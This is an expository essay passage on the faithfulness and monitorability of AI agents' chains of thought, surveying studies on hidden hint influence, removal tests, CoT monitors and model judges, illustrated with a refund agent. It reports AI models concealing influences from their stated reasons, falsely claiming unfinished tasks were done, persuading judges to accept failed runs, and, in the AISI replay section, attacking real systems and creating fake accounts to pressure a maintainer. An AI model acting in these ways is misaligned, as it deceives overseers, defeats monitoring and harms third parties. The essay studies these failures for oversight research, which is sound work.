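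The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's opinion. Young cites another study, by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score can therefore hide large differences in how often a model acknowledges different kinds of influence.

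The rates are less certain than their decimals suggest, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it when they reply. They may instead just leave it out of a short answer, as they leave out most of their working. Either way, a shop that keeps only the explanation its agent sends to the customer discards the more informative text.

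The shop could run the same test on its refund agent by submitting 200 simulated claims twice, once unchanged and once with a note on the customer's file saying they have 50,000 followers online. If the note turned many refusals into payments while the agent's reasons still mentioned only delivery dates, the shop would have found an influence it couldn't have found by reading the reasons.

### The removal test

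The removal test checks whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. Researchers delete or alter part of a chain of thought the model has written, then have the model answer from the edited version. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

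Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a version of the test to 16 models on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and called a step necessary if the answer changed without it. They also gave the model each step by itself, and called the step sufficient if the model still reached its answer. They combine the two rates into a single score:

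$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

The score is close to 1 when every step matters and no single step is enough. The results below are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for solving school maths problems.

| Model | Reviews: steps necessary | Reviews: steps sufficient | Maths: steps necessary | Maths: steps sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
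| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most general-purpose models' answers barely depended on any single reasoning step. Given a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several steps about the word "slow", the critical tone and the reviewer's dissatisfaction. It still answered "negative" whichever step the researchers removed, and any one step was enough to produce that answer. At the other extreme, 74% to 88% of the steps OpenAI's o4-mini wrote were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions.

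A low score doesn't show that the stated reasons are false, although Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative". The steps about that review repeat each other, so if one is removed, the others still support the answer. A refund agent's reasoning would also be classed as decorative if it stated "the parcel arrived 12 days ago" in two places. For three models the researchers had classed as decorative, between 3% and 18% of steps were necessary on reviews with only one signal. That share rose to between 28% and 35% on reviews the researchers wrote with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

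The figures for o4-mini also look too extreme. A model that guessed whether a review was positive or negative would be right about half the time, yet o4-mini recovered its answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time. It may often have given no usable answer when it received altered reasoning. If the test counted those cases as changed answers, the test would overstate how much the model relied on each step. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is easier to believe, because deleting a line from a calculation usually spoils it.

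Asking a model to reason more carefully made its reasoning longer but barely more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share that were necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* raises a more basic objection to tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. Suppose someone asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. If you regain control and finish the sentence with "French", the test counts you as unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from your stated reasons, even though you didn't choose those reasons and your answer is true. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were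 less faithful by their measures. The essay attributes much of this to larger models already knowing more of the answers, which Lanham and colleagues also proposed and found some evidence for.

### When the task requires written reasoning

That objection suggests that unfaithfulness may occur mostly on easy questions. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a report. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text, so it needs the scratchpad for long calculations. It doesn't need the scratchpad to use a hint that simply states the answer, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear there.

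METR tested this with maths problems whose answers were whole numbers. It chose problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue. If the model now answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also asked each model to solve the clues without writing anything first, to find out which ones required written reasoning.

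In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's because a model can pass by showing its working, without admitting that it used the clue. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", for example, a model passes even if it claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, as long as it then visibly adds 7. When METR required models to admit that they had used the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues, so a reader could usually see what a model had calculated but not always where it got the numbers.

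METR then asked whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue, even when the model didn't admit it. It used OpenAI's o3 as the detector, giving it the maths problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. It still caught 99% when the clue was simple enough to use without any written reasoning.

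Even a detector this good would produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 refund decisions, 100 of them for an improper reason. At METR's rates, the detector would catch 99 of these and also flag about 376 of the 9,900 proper decisions, so only about one flag in five would be right. Staff would still have about 475 decisions to read instead of 10,000.

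The experiment may make models look more open than they usually are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that made the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often. It reports that the results held up against modest attempts to get models to disguise their reasoning.

Dhoot and Hao (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication on newer models. They tested 11 models from six families to check a result that Emmons and colleagues had obtained only with Google's Gemini. They compared how often a model silently adopted a hinted wrong answer with how often it chose that answer without a hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that the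 model had to decode by arithmetic, the largest difference was 5 points. When models followed these complex hints, they wrote out the decoding.

Some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, and others because they were less inclined to cheat when cheating took more work. Dhoot and Hao say that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. They also found that the tasks that require written reasoning differ from model to model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. So if a company has shown that its agent can't do a task without written reasoning, it has to check again when it changes the model.

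Models usually decoded hints in writing, even when they could do it silently. For every combination of model and task, models concealed the hint in fewer than 30% of the runs in which they followed it. Dhoot and Hao warn that models aren't forced to be this open, so they could stop if developers trained them against a monitor.

These results are more reassuring about elaborate misconduct than about ordinary bias. An agent planning a theft over fifty steps would probably have to write down some of the plan. But working out that 12 is less than 30, or favouring a customer because of a note on the file, takes almost no reasoning. Most of a refund agent's decisions are this easy, so an improper influence on them need not appear in the text.

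### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Many things influence a model's answer at once, and any explanation short enough to read has to leave some of them out, as people's explanations do too. By this argument, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still accurately describe part of what happened.

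They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful. They then tested the same explanations in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In another, they altered the model to unlearn a particular reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could examine this way contained a step that affected the answer, so some explanations that failed the hint test included reasoning the model partly relied on.

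Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it. A note about a customer's followers might lead the refund agent to look harder for a delivery problem, find one and cite it. The problem would be real and the agent's argument might be sound, but the agent would refuse a refund to a customer who had the same problem and no followers.

To see whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances, Zaman and Srivastava generated many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of 16 explanations would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference. They accept that those omissions look like genuine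 unfaithfulness.

Even the 90% figure offers a reviewer little reassurance, because reviewers normally get only one explanation for each decision. If every attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An explanation that lists only true reasons can still omit the one that decided the outcome, and a customer who relies on it to contest a refusal may argue about the wrong thing.

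### Monitorability

A reviewer who wants to stop bad payments may only need to tell from the agent's text that a payment is improper, even if the text doesn't give a complete account of the agent's reasons. Monitorability is how well a reader can do this. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. If the refund agent writes "this customer could embarrass us online" and then cites the delivery date as its reason, its explanation is misleading, but the reviewer can still tell that the payment is improper.

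A faithful explanation can also be unmonitorable. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of one written in French for a monitor that can't read French. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. It also depends on the property being monitored, since a text that reveals cheating may not reveal bias.

To measure it, the testers need to know the right answer about the agent's behaviour without relying on its reasoning. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

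- In an intervention test, they change something in the task and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In one set of medical cases, they added the patient's own opinion of the diagnosis.
- In a process test, they use maths and physics problems that people can solve in only a few known ways. When the model gets the right answer, they ask whether the monitor can find one of those methods in the text.
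- In an outcome-property test, the result itself shows what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes the tests anyway, the agent must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.

They score the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears:

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

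Plain accuracy would be misleading. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. On this measure it scores zero, as does a monitor that always raises an alarm. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and METR's detector would score about 0.96.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options when it has no hint, and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 85% of runs. From these two rates, a tester can calculate the smallest share of those choices that the hint must have caused:

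$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

The true share in this example is 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, but a tester who sees only the answers can't know that. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor the maximum sensitivity score if it detects an influence in at least 71% of the runs that ended in the hinted answer. This is lenient, since a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced runs and still get the maximum score. The problem is smaller when the model would rarely have chosen the hinted answer anyway, so they recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

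Guan and colleagues compared three monitors. They gave one only the chain of thought, another only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third everything. The monitor with only the chain of thought did much better than the one with only actions and answers, and the monitor with everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

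This is the most direct evidence against judging agents only by their recorded actions, but the choice of questions explains part of the gap. Intervention and process tests are about why a model gave an answer or how it reached it, and a log of actions seldom shows either. The log is plainly better for checking whether the refund agent opened the order record. In addition, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret the reasoning of other OpenAI models unusually well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score of the models tested when the monitor saw only its reasoning, though it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions.

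The chain of thought was least useful for catching simple lies. In some tasks, the agent's tools all failed or essential information was missing, and the agent sometimes claimed to have finished anyway. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors couldn't detect some of these false claims, probably because an agent doesn't need to plan to write "done". A state check or the log easily exposes such claims.

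Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped in many of the tests. OpenAI has since released many of its tests and published results for its own models up to GPT-5.4.

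Other developers have begun to use the tests on models that don't reason entirely in words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing both words and lists of numbers from one draft to the next. The researchers found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. They could also reduce the numbers to a few likely words at each position without worsening the model's performance, so less reasoning was hidden there than its design allowed. They caution that models with other designs or training may be much harder to read.

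Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during misconfigured tests. A monitor later flagged about 50% of their actions when it didn't see their reasoning, but 1% when it did.

### The AISI replays

The attacks that AISI discovered in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test an agent's stated reasons in a serious case. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.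 AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulated copies of the original environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

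If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nobody was real, it should have held back in those situations, so its stated reason probably doesn't fully explain the attacks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may answer a direct question differently from how it reasons during a task.

The reasoning was still informative about what the model was doing. Someone who read the model's claim that the maintainer was probably simulated would have known that it was considering an attack on a maintainer, and could have stopped it. The danger was in accepting that claim as an excuse for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

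## Whether a judge can tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning

An agent can report its reasons faithfully and still reason badly, so somebody has to assess them. If the refund agent honestly writes that it is paying because the customer is loyal, a reviewer still has to notice that the shop has no loyalty rule. Researchers can test how well people do this by giving them right and wrong advice from an AI, with and without its reasons, and counting how often they accept the advice in each case.

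A helpful explanation makes people accept more of an AI's right advice and less of its wrong advice, while a merely persuasive one makes them accept more of both. People's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of explanation they were given, because when an AI is usually right, accepting more of its advice improves their accuracy on average.

### Experiments with people

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

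In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no citation supporting the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it.

Looking for a supporting citation is sensible. On questions rated by three doctors, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But this check fails when a source seems to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so some doctors may have seen support in a source because they already found the answer convincing. They also had no group that saw the answers without citations.

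Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned explanations at random in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI helping them was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some people saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with the AI's help in two of these groups.

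| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did better overall, but only because the AI was right five times out of six. If p is the AI's accuracy, the advantage of the explanation over the bare answer, in percentage points, is

$$p(13.4 - 8.6) - (1-p)(21.1 - 14.6) = 11.3p - 6.5$$

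This is zero when p is about 0.58. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less often than that, the explanations would do more harm than good.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's account of the difference, which is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task, which fits this account. But without help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

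Expertise doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI whose ratings were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong ratings cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment didn't test the effect of explanations.

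The best evidence that explanations help comes from a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

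Spitzer and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the short answer followed wrong diagnoses 25.0% of the time when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice. The step-by-step format still did better than the others after a statistical adjustment for this. It made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though that comparison leaves out cases in which the AI's help mattered more.

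The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on whether the reasoning was sound. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it was incorrect. Some may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the argument.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in a model depended most on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of them contained mistakes.

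A reviewer who already knows the answer doesn't need the reasoning, so the more important case is when people can't check the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this case with five groups of 25 high school graduates, using very hard science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. In this table, the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other two columns.

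| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are persuasive but not informative. This seems too strong, because people who read them accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Chains of thought improved overall accuracy as much as the arguments for and against did, but only the arguments noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or ten points could easily be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that even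 the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

### Ersatz understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned that explanations of medical prediction models can be misleading. A second algorithm often produces the explanation by approximating what the model does. The approximation may not contain the model's actual reasons, so doctors who read it can falsely believe they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials and on how a device performs in the hands of its intended users.

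They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would accept a less accurate model in these cases if its rules were simple enough for people to inspect in advance.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that such explanations can improve a doctor's functional understanding of a system. A doctor might learn, for instance, which kinds of image it tends to get wrong. Researchers can test whether the doctor has learned this, since a doctor who understands the system's weaknesses should reject more of its wrong advice.

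Making explanations more faithful wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which some people could see the exact formula a model used, which is a completely faithful account of how it reached its answers. These people caught fewer of the model's obvious mistakes than people who saw no explanation.

### Model judges

Few companies can pay people to read every agent's reasoning, so testers often use another model instead. Sakib and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score the reasoning of web agents and compared its scores with those of human experts on 100 cases. The correlation was 0.92, where 0 means the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

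That is close agreement, but the judge had an easier job than most reviewers because it received the right decision and the key facts for each case. The result shows that a model can compare reasoning with an answer key, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can recognise a bad argument without one. Correlation also ignores constant bias. A judge that scored every run 0.2 higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but would pass more bad reasoning at any given pass mark.

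Sakib and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 score 480 pieces of reasoning again, to see whether it would rank the eight agents in the same order. They did this twice and reported the better result for each type of case. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.92 for forum moderation, 0.68 for Wikipedia edits and 0.62 for shop refunds and fraud. They attribute the low figure for the shop to decisions with several competing considerations, which two competent judges can score differently. A retailer that wants the agent that reasons best about refunds might therefore choose a different one if it used a different judge.

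Model judges can also be persuaded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the text of an agent's reasoning can make them accept failed runs.

One defence is to make the judge check the agent's claims against records. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) tried this on agents that build prediction models from data. They collected 60 short passages of reasoning, 12 valid and 48 with one of four kinds of flaw. Their validator had to compare each passage with logs, settings and code, name any error and cite the evidence. It also used fixed rules to check numbers and logical consistency. They compared it with a model judge that had no such structure and with a program that searched for keywords. The table gives the number of passages each assessed correctly.

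| Type of passage (12 of each) | Validator citing evidence | Unstructured judge | Keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Invented fact | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Logical contradiction | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong number | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the action | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **75.0%** | **26.7%** | **28.3%** |

The validator did far better, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Guessing at random whether each passage was valid would be right about half the time, so a score of 26.7% is suspiciously low. It would make more sense if a judge also had to name the right type of error to get credit. The validator used GPT-4 and the unstructured judge used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the requirement to cite evidence. Both models are now old.

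The validator caught only half of the passages in which the reasoning didn't match what the agent did. This was its weakest result, and the most worrying one for anyone who relies on an agent's reasons. If the refund agent wrote that it was refusing a claim and then paid it, comparing the reasoning with the log should reveal the mismatch. Du and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors were borderline cases, in which the reasoning was partly correct but fitted the action poorly.

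### How many accepted runs are good

An imperfect judge can still be useful, but small differences in how many failures it accepts can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 600 right, and a judge accepts 540 (90%) of those good runs. If the judge also accepts 40 (10%) of the 400 failures, 93% of the 580 runs it accepts are good. If it accepts 120 (30%) of the failures, that share falls to 82%.

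With the fall from 93% to 82%, the shop has three times as many wrong decisions to correct. Looking at how the judge treats good runs would not reveal the change, because it accepts the same 540 in both cases.

More generally, if s is the share of runs that succeed, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts and f is its false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of accepted runs that are good} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,f}$$

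The result depends on the agent as well as the judge. With a still at 90%, the formula gives:

| Share of runs that succeed | Judge accepts 10% of failures | Judge accepts 30% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 43% |
| 60% | 93% | 82% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 98.3% |

A lenient judge does little damage when the agent is nearly always right, but it is dangerous on hard tasks, where most runs fail and people most want a judge's help.

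Du and colleagues' results show that both false positive rates in the example are realistic. In a separate test, they planted 75 textbook mistakes among 125 of an agent's decisions, such as letting information from the test data leak into training. Their system accepted 45 of the 50 sound decisions (90%) and 7 of the 75 faulty ones (9%), very close to the example's 90% and 10%. When their validator assessed written reasoning, it misjudged 13 of the 48 flawed passages, or 27%. If it accepted all 13 as valid, its false positive rate was close to that of the more lenient judge.

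The graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment did much worse than either. When they could see the chain of thought, only 58% of the answers they accepted were right, and accepting answers at random would have given about 50%.

To measure its judge's false positive rate, a team needs a set of runs, including many failures, whose results it has already established without the judge. It has to measure the rate again whenever it changes the agent, because a new agent that fails just as often but explains itself more convincingly could get more failures past the same judge.

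### When a machine can check the argument

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether an argument is valid. Suppose a company posts several hundred proofs by an AI model, only some of them with code that a computer can check. Mathematicians have to read the rest and decide whether they work, and a fluent proof with one wrong sign can look much like a correct one.

Lean is a programming language in which people, or models, write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core checks each proof and accepts a step only if that step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something it has already checked. Suppose a proof replaces −(x − y) with −x − y instead of −x + y. A tired reader might miss the error, but Lean would reject the proof, however well the author had explained it, because no general rule allows that step.

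When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. A reader can rely on that result without following the argument or finding it convincing. But someone still has to read the statement, because Lean cannot check whether it matches what the author meant to prove.

A formal statement can differ from the intended claim in ways that are easy to miss. If its assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a whole number to be both even and odd, any conclusion follows from them and the theorem is worthless. A definition may cover fewer cases than its name suggests. The code may prove only one step of a manuscript's argument. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof and marks it with a warning, so a reader should check for gaps and extra axioms.

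Checking all this is usually much easier than checking the proof. The statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages, and mathematicians can write the statement using a shared library of definitions that many others have used. A reader still has to use judgment, but on much less material.

The same method could help with part of a refund agent's work. Suppose the shop wants a proof that its payment program pays only customers whose parcels arrived within the last 30 days. A programmer numbers the days of the year and writes the condition as "today minus the delivery day is at most 30", using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These have no negative values, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean. If today is day 90 and the parcel is due on day 100, the difference is 0, which is less than 30, and the program pays for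 a parcel that hasn't arrived. Lean would still accept the proof, because the program does what the formal statement requires.

Even with the right statement, Lean could check only the steps of the agent's argument, not its facts. Mathematicians choose their axioms and definitions, but the shop's case depends on when a parcel actually arrived. Lean can confirm that 42 days is more than 30, but someone still has to check whether the courier entered the right date.

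## Whether success by unsound reasoning carries over to new cases

A shop may discover that its refund agent has been refunding the right customers for a bad reason. The shop must then judge whether the agent will keep getting refunds right. The agent's reasoning matters to that judgment only if knowing how the agent succeeded helps predict whether it will get the next refund right.

### Two agents

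Suppose Agent A always uses a general method, which succeeds 90% of the time on any task. Agent B uses the same method half the time. The other half, it takes a shortcut that succeeds on 95% of test tasks but only 20% of new ones.

| | Success on test tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agent B** | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 95% = 92.5% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% |

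A shop that chose by test score would pick Agent B, which would fail almost half the time if every task it was then given were new.

More successes on the same test don't solve the problem. Suppose the shop has one of these agents and thinks each is equally likely, so it expects a 72.5% success rate on new tasks. The agent then passes ten test tasks in a row. Agent B is slightly more likely than Agent A to do this, so the probability that the shop has Agent B rises to

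$$\frac{0.925^{10}}{0.925^{10} + 0.9^{10}} \approx 57\%$$

and the forecast falls to about 70%. But if someone reads the ten runs and finds the general method in all of them, the forecast rises to about 90%, because Agent B would hardly ever produce such a series. A single use of the shortcut would identify Agent B and lower the forecast to 55%.

In this example, the reader can always tell which method the agent used and knows that the shortcut fails on new tasks. Researchers studying real agents have to determine which method an agent used and whether that method fails on new tasks.

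### Shortcuts in real models

As Nwadike and colleagues point out, a model can reach a right answer by recalling it, by following a familiar association or by working through the problem. A model that has seen only three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a pattern.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes models that behave much like Agent B. It tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with small changes that altered the right answer. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's standard solution. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), three open-weight models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of maths problems even when the edits should have made no difference, such as replacing "$5" with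 "5 dollars".

Both experiments exposed weak methods by changing the tasks and comparing the answers. Someone who judges agents by outcomes could do the same, but they would have to know what to change. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from separate collections, so a model could succeed by learning differences between the collections. The researchers warn that such shortcuts can also work on X-rays from outside the training data, so even an external test may not expose them.

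### Scientific agents that ignore evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating a microscope. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent must identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for changes, without using up the sample. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds.

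To find reasoning faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments. It then linked steps that depended on each other, and had to quote the run to support every label and link. Faults appear as patterns in the resulting map. For example, a hypothesis that never leads to a test is an untested claim. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

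| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and then ignored it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, but still submitted the molecule.

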